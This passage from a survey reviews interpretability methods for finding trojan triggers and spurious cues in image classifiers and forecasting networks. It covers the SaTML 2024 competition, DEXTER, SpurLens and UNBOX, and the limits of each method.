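A 2024 competition reused the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an improved generator of adversarial patches beat the earlier best score of 49 per cent. Entrants also tried to guess four secret triggers, all natural objects. The patch generator and TextCAVs, which produces words rather than images, each found all four. Tagade and Rumbelow, who used a form of activation maximisation, found the spoon, the carrot and the chair but mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. Both perfect entries compared the faulty network with a clean one, which an investigator of a real fault may not have. The methods still could not identify style triggers.

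Trigger hunting has since spread to other kinds of model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a competition to identify triggers in networks that forecast time series. For image classifiers, recent work has concentrated on spurious cues. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), maximising the "llama" logit produced the diamond pattern of wire fences, which often appear in photographs of llamas. *Probing the Probes* compared concept directions found from whole-image labels with those found from object outlines. Images that maximised the label-based directions contained more water around boats and more road around cars. In both studies a person could see the cue in the maximised image, but the images were made by maximising a logit or a direction, not a single unit.

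*DEXTER* also studied the penultimate-layer units from Salient ImageNet. A hundred people compared heatmaps on real photographs with images generated by *DEXTER* and by an earlier method, both of which use diffusion. They more often judged *DEXTER*'s images to match the highlighted region in meaning or context, and the earlier method's images to match it in shape, texture or colour. The photographs were the standard for comparison, so participants did not have to discover any cue that the photographs did not show.

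Other methods do not look inside the network. *SpurLens* (2025) has GPT-4 propose 32 possible spurious cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes and tests multimodal language models on them. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turns activation maximisation into a search over text. A diffusion model generates an image from a prompt, the classifier returns the probability of the target class, and two language-model agents revise the prompt according to whether the probability rose or fell. The search keeps a list of the words that scored well. The paper reports results competitive with methods that have access to the weights on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the species of bird tends to go with a background of land or water.

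The prompt may still omit a cue. If it mentions only a duck and the diffusion model adds a pond, the pond can raise the probability while the increase is attributed to the word "duck". The search also uses only probabilities, so it can't identify any unit's contribution from the final weights, as Wong and colleagues did when they traced an error to a single unit.
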